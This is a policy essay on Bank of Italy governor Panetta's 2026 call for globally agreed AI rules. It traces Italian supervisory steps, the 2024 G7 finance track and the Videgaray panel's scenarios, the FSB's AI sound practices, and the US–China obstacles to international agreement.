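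On 17 July, in its *Comunicazione al mercato*, Banca d'Italia asked the firms it supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and IT security. With Ivass, it also told banks, other financial firms and insurers to assess how advanced AI affects their cybersecurity. According to DB Formazione's course notice *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), they must report by 31 December 2026 on their exposure and on whether their safeguards are adequate. The ECB asked the large banks for a plan to strengthen their cyber controls.

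The written assessment matters more than the announcement in May, because a supervisor can check it against what its inspectors find. A small bank may well hire a consultant to write the assessment, and Banca d'Italia will have to ask whether the bank's board understands it.

Banca d'Italia also continued its work with other institutions, holding a seminar in Rome on 9 October on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models (Banca d'Italia, *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). In November, it and Italy's markets, insurance and pension fund supervisors agreed to share information with the Guardia di Finanza, the financial police (Banca d'Italia, *Le Autorità DORA e la Guardia di Finanza rafforzano la collaborazione*, 2026). In late October, Panetta listed operational resilience among the things that a changing payments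 system must preserve, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. These steps involve financial firms and public authorities but do not commit AI developers to anything.

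## The 2024 G7 presidency and the call for global rules

The biggest AI developers are outside Italy and mostly outside Europe, so Panetta can influence them only by persuasion or through international agreement. He had already worked on AI internationally in 2024, when Italy held the G7 presidency. He and Giancarlo Giorgetti, Italy's economy minister, chaired the finance track, in which finance ministers and central bank governors meet several times a year. The group issues joint statements, which are political promises and not legally binding.

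The G7's digital ministers worked on AI separately, and Panetta did not chair their meetings. They met on 14-15 March and 10 October, according to *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* (2025). They continued the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started in 2023 and which had produced eleven principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In July 2024 the OECD began testing a framework for those companies to report how they follow the code, according to Maremonti's *The G7 and AI Governance* (2024). Officials later finalised the framework and planned an online form for early 2025, according to the Italian government's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework for Advanced AI Systems*. The digital ministers' reporting framework was the closest the G7 came that year to rules for AI developers.

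### From Stresa to Washington

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors discussed AI at Stresa on 23-25 May 2024. In their communiqué (G7, 2024), they wrote that AI could raise productivity but brought risks for jobs and financial stability, for example through herd behaviour, in which many investors react the same way at once. They agreed to study AI's effects on subjects including the economy, public finances, financial stability, workers' skills and the environment, and to share experiences to "forge a common G7 view", but did not commit their countries to any rule on AI. They also asked the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which had just run a cross-border exercise, to do more to prepare the financial sector for attacks.

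Panetta gave his own view in July, on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. He said that it was too early to know how AI would affect the economy, and that everyone expected a positive effect but with risks "in terms of concentration of power, possible inequalities and effects on employment", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Giorgetti* (2024) reported. The newspaper put the risk to jobs in its headline, but Panetta named concentration of power first. The Stresa communiqué's passage on AI had barely touched on that risk, and mentioned competition only as something that could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Panetta was therefore worried about concentrated power nearly two years before he asked for global rules.

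The ministers and governors met again in Washington on 25 October and announced in their statement (G7, 2024) that they had set up a panel of experts to write a report on what AI meant for economic and financial policy. They received the report on 19 December, at their last meeting under Italy's presidency, according to a newsletter item, *Artificial Intelligence and economic and financial policymaking*.

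### The Videgaray report

Luis Videgaray of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former Mexican finance minister, chaired the panel of eight, which included economists, computer scientists and a law professor. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024) advised governments to prepare for several possible futures rather than just one, because experts disagree deeply about how fast AI will improve.

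The panel described three scenarios. In the first, AI spreads gradually, as computers and the internet did, and finance has time to adjust. In the other two, developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, in about 20 years in one and three to five years in the other. The panel warned that in the fastest scenario people could lose control over the financial system, while mass job losses led to loan defaults. Each government would fill in a table with these scenarios along the top and its policy tools down the side, from training and taxes to financial regulation. It could then see which policies would work in every scenario and where it had no policy ready.

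The chapter on financial stability describes what could happen if many banks and funds build their tools on the same few AI models. The tools would have the same flaws, so an unusual event could lead all of them to misjudge a risk at once and sell the same assets. Falling prices would then trigger more selling. The panel recalled the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped push major US share indices down by 7% within 15 minutes. Regulators needed five months to report on the causes, and experts still dispute their findings. Newer AI systems are harder to explain than the trading programs of 2010, so investigating a similar crash could take longer.

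The panel also thought competition might make this worse. A bank that rushes out a poorly tested system gets the profit, while the whole financial system bears much of the losses from a crash. Firms will therefore test too little unless regulators force them to test more.

That is a good argument for regulation, but the panel's ten recommendations are fairly mild. The panel recommended that finance ministries and central banks review their approach to AI every year, hire people who understand it and be open about trade-offs, such as accepting a less accurate credit model because the bank can explain it. It wanted governments to act immediately on cybersecurity, and suggested dedicated task forces, AI tools for detecting threats, regular tests of public institutions' defences and shared intelligence across borders. It also wanted guidelines for banks that build on general-purpose models, covering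 checks for accuracy and fairness and providers' disclosure of their models' limits.

None of the finance track's AI work that year was binding. The panel called its recommendations "advisory/non-binding" and noted that individual members might not endorse all of them. The ministers and governors who commissioned the report were not obliged to follow it. Seven governments and their central banks had to agree on every sentence of the communiqués, so these cannot be treated as Panetta's personal opinions.

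The panel's advice on global rules differs from what Panetta later said. The panel wanted countries to share knowledge and jointly monitor AI in finance, and hoped the OECD could help bring their approaches closer. But it expected each country to set its own policies, depending on its laws, culture and attitude to risk, and saw no single approach that would suit everyone.

### The call of May 2026

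In the closing passage of his Concluding Remarks, Panetta said that the technological revolution would not spread prosperity by itself and "must be governed" (quotations are from the Bank of Italy's English text). He said AI had to serve people and society, "not the concentration of technological power". He wanted rules to protect pluralism, open markets, competition and the dignity of work, and said the rules had to be "agreed at global level".

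He did not say which institution should write the rules, whether they needed a treaty or how anyone would enforce them, so his call was more a statement of principle than a proposal. The rest of the address gives some idea of what he had in mind, because much of it defends the international economic order that governments built after the Second World War. In his view, that order succeeded by managing tensions between countries through shared rules. He thought a return to it unrealistic, however, and wanted closer ties with countries that still value common rules. Panetta did not apply this approach to AI himself, but it would mean starting with a group of willing countries, well short of a global agreement.

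As evidence of concentration, he said that five large US firms hold around three quarters of the world's computing capacity. He did not name the firms or provide an endnote for the figure. He added that most general-purpose models come from the United States, that China is rapidly closing the gap and that Europe is behind.

The figure supports his worry about power better than a worry about prices. Videgaray and colleagues found fierce competition among AI developers in late 2024, with the leading models close in quality. The price of using a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 had fallen 240-fold in 18 months. They also warned that training a single leading model could cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which might leave only a few companies able to compete. An Italian manufacturer benefits from a price war between five American companies while it lasts, but all five are under the authority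 of one government even when their prices are low.

### What national rules can and cannot do

If Italy alone required developers to test new models for hacking ability before releasing them, an American developer with no business in Italy could ignore the rule. One that did business there could withhold the model from Italian customers, leaving Italian banks without a tool that attackers elsewhere could still use.

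Sarah Breeden, a Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, gave another reason to doubt that one country can manage this alone. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a conference in Sintra, Portugal, Breeden (2026) said that open models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that users can get around their safeguards. So even a strict rule on a few leading companies might delay criminals by less than a year. An international agreement would have the same weakness if it left out any country with capable developers.

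Governments may also hesitate to act first, because a country that imposes costly rules could lose investment to one that does not. The panel makes a similar argument about banks that test too little, although a regulator can make all banks act together and no authority can do the same with governments.

Still, a jurisdiction with a large market can regulate a lot on its own. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems there, and a supplier would need a strong reason to give up so many customers. EU competition authorities can also act against a foreign company that abuses its position in Europe. On the dignity of work, Italian labour law binds an employer in Italy wherever its software comes from. Panetta's case for global rules is therefore fairly weak on work, where national law already applies to the people who make the decisions. It is stronger on the concentration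 of computing capacity, because most of that capacity belongs to companies that Europe can fine but would find very hard to break up.

### The United States, China and the limits of the G7

Rules against concentrated technological power would need American consent because they would fall mainly on American companies. In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", although he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026).

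That condition is difficult to meet without China's agreement. If American companies slowed down while Chinese ones kept going, the United States would lose some of its lead, and China would likewise lose ground by slowing down alone. Under an agreement, each government would need a way it trusted to check that the other was complying. Panetta remarks that China is catching up quickly. If he is right, a deal is harder in one respect, because the leader has more to fear from a pause, and rules without China would cover a shrinking share of the technology.

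The G7 is poorly placed to establish global rules for AI. China is not a member, and the finance chiefs at Stresa criticised its industrial policies in the same communiqué in which they discussed AI. They held a session on AI's global implications with Brazil, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Mauritania, which represented the African Union, but not with China. The members also disagree among themselves, and Maremonti contrasted the American preference for voluntary commitments with the EU's risk-based law. She also pointed out that the G7 has no permanent bodies to carry a policy from one presidency to the next, so it depends on organisations like the OECD for continuity.

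### What finance authorities can do without a treaty

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider membership than the G7 and coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China. In June 2026 it proposed twelve "sound practices" for banks and other financial firms that adopt AI (FSB, 2026). Four concern how a firm's leaders govern AI, six concern the development and use of AI systems, and two concern cyber risks and outside suppliers. According to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), the practices cover choosing a model, managing its data, explaining its results and keeping people in charge. A bank buying software to approve loans could use them as a checklist. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported that the FSB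 published the final report in October, still with twelve practices.

The FSB said in June that the practices were not an international standard and that it had not written them for the recent risks from the most advanced models, although some would help. So they give little protection against the sort of attack that Mythos made banks fear. Bailey (2026) warned separately about those risks in August in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Many financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the weaknesses that AI creates, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

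Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, chairs the FSB committee responsible for this work, and she presented the final report as something the United States would deliver through its work in the G20. The US government can evidently support common guidance on AI when it is voluntary and limited to finance, but Panetta was asking for much more.

Voluntary cooperation in finance can become firmer over time. The international bank capital standards known as Basel III took effect without a treaty, as countries wrote them into their own laws. But this is slow. In October 2024, some fourteen years after the first version, the G7 finance chiefs were still promising to implement them "in full, consistently and as soon as possible". AI may be advancing too quickly for that. Breeden said that the length of software task AI could complete had been doubling about every seven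 months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and that the pace might have increased again since then.

She argued for cooperation because problems can spread between countries. Banks in many countries depend on the same technology, large banks operate across borders, and they share the systems that settle payments and trades. The FSB was created in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and she argued that authorities should not wait for another crisis before building the cooperation they need.

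Breeden also made practical suggestions, most of which need no new international agreement. She said authorities should prepare for disruption at several firms at once, test its effects in advance and agree with the industry how to respond. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services during an attack, as Ukraine has planned for since 2022. The Bank of England was also working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate markets in which AI agents trade. They want to learn which designs make the agents behave like a herd, the danger that worried ministers at Stresa. Regulators might eventually want a way to halt such trading across a whole market.

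The G7 can help with this kind of work, even if it cannot write global rules. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had encouraged countries to monitor AI-related cyber risks and to work with companies and universities. On 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after Panetta's address, G7 leaders meeting in Évian asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of advanced AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the cyber group to improve information sharing. Panetta is one of those governors, so he can use these discussions to argue his case to both the American authorities and the companies.

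But the leaders asked for discussion and did not mention rules. Finance authorities also have little say over most of what Panetta wants to protect. They can require a bank to plan for losing its AI supplier, but they cannot limit how much of the world's computing capacity that supplier owns. Other parts of government are responsible for protecting pluralism and the dignity of work.
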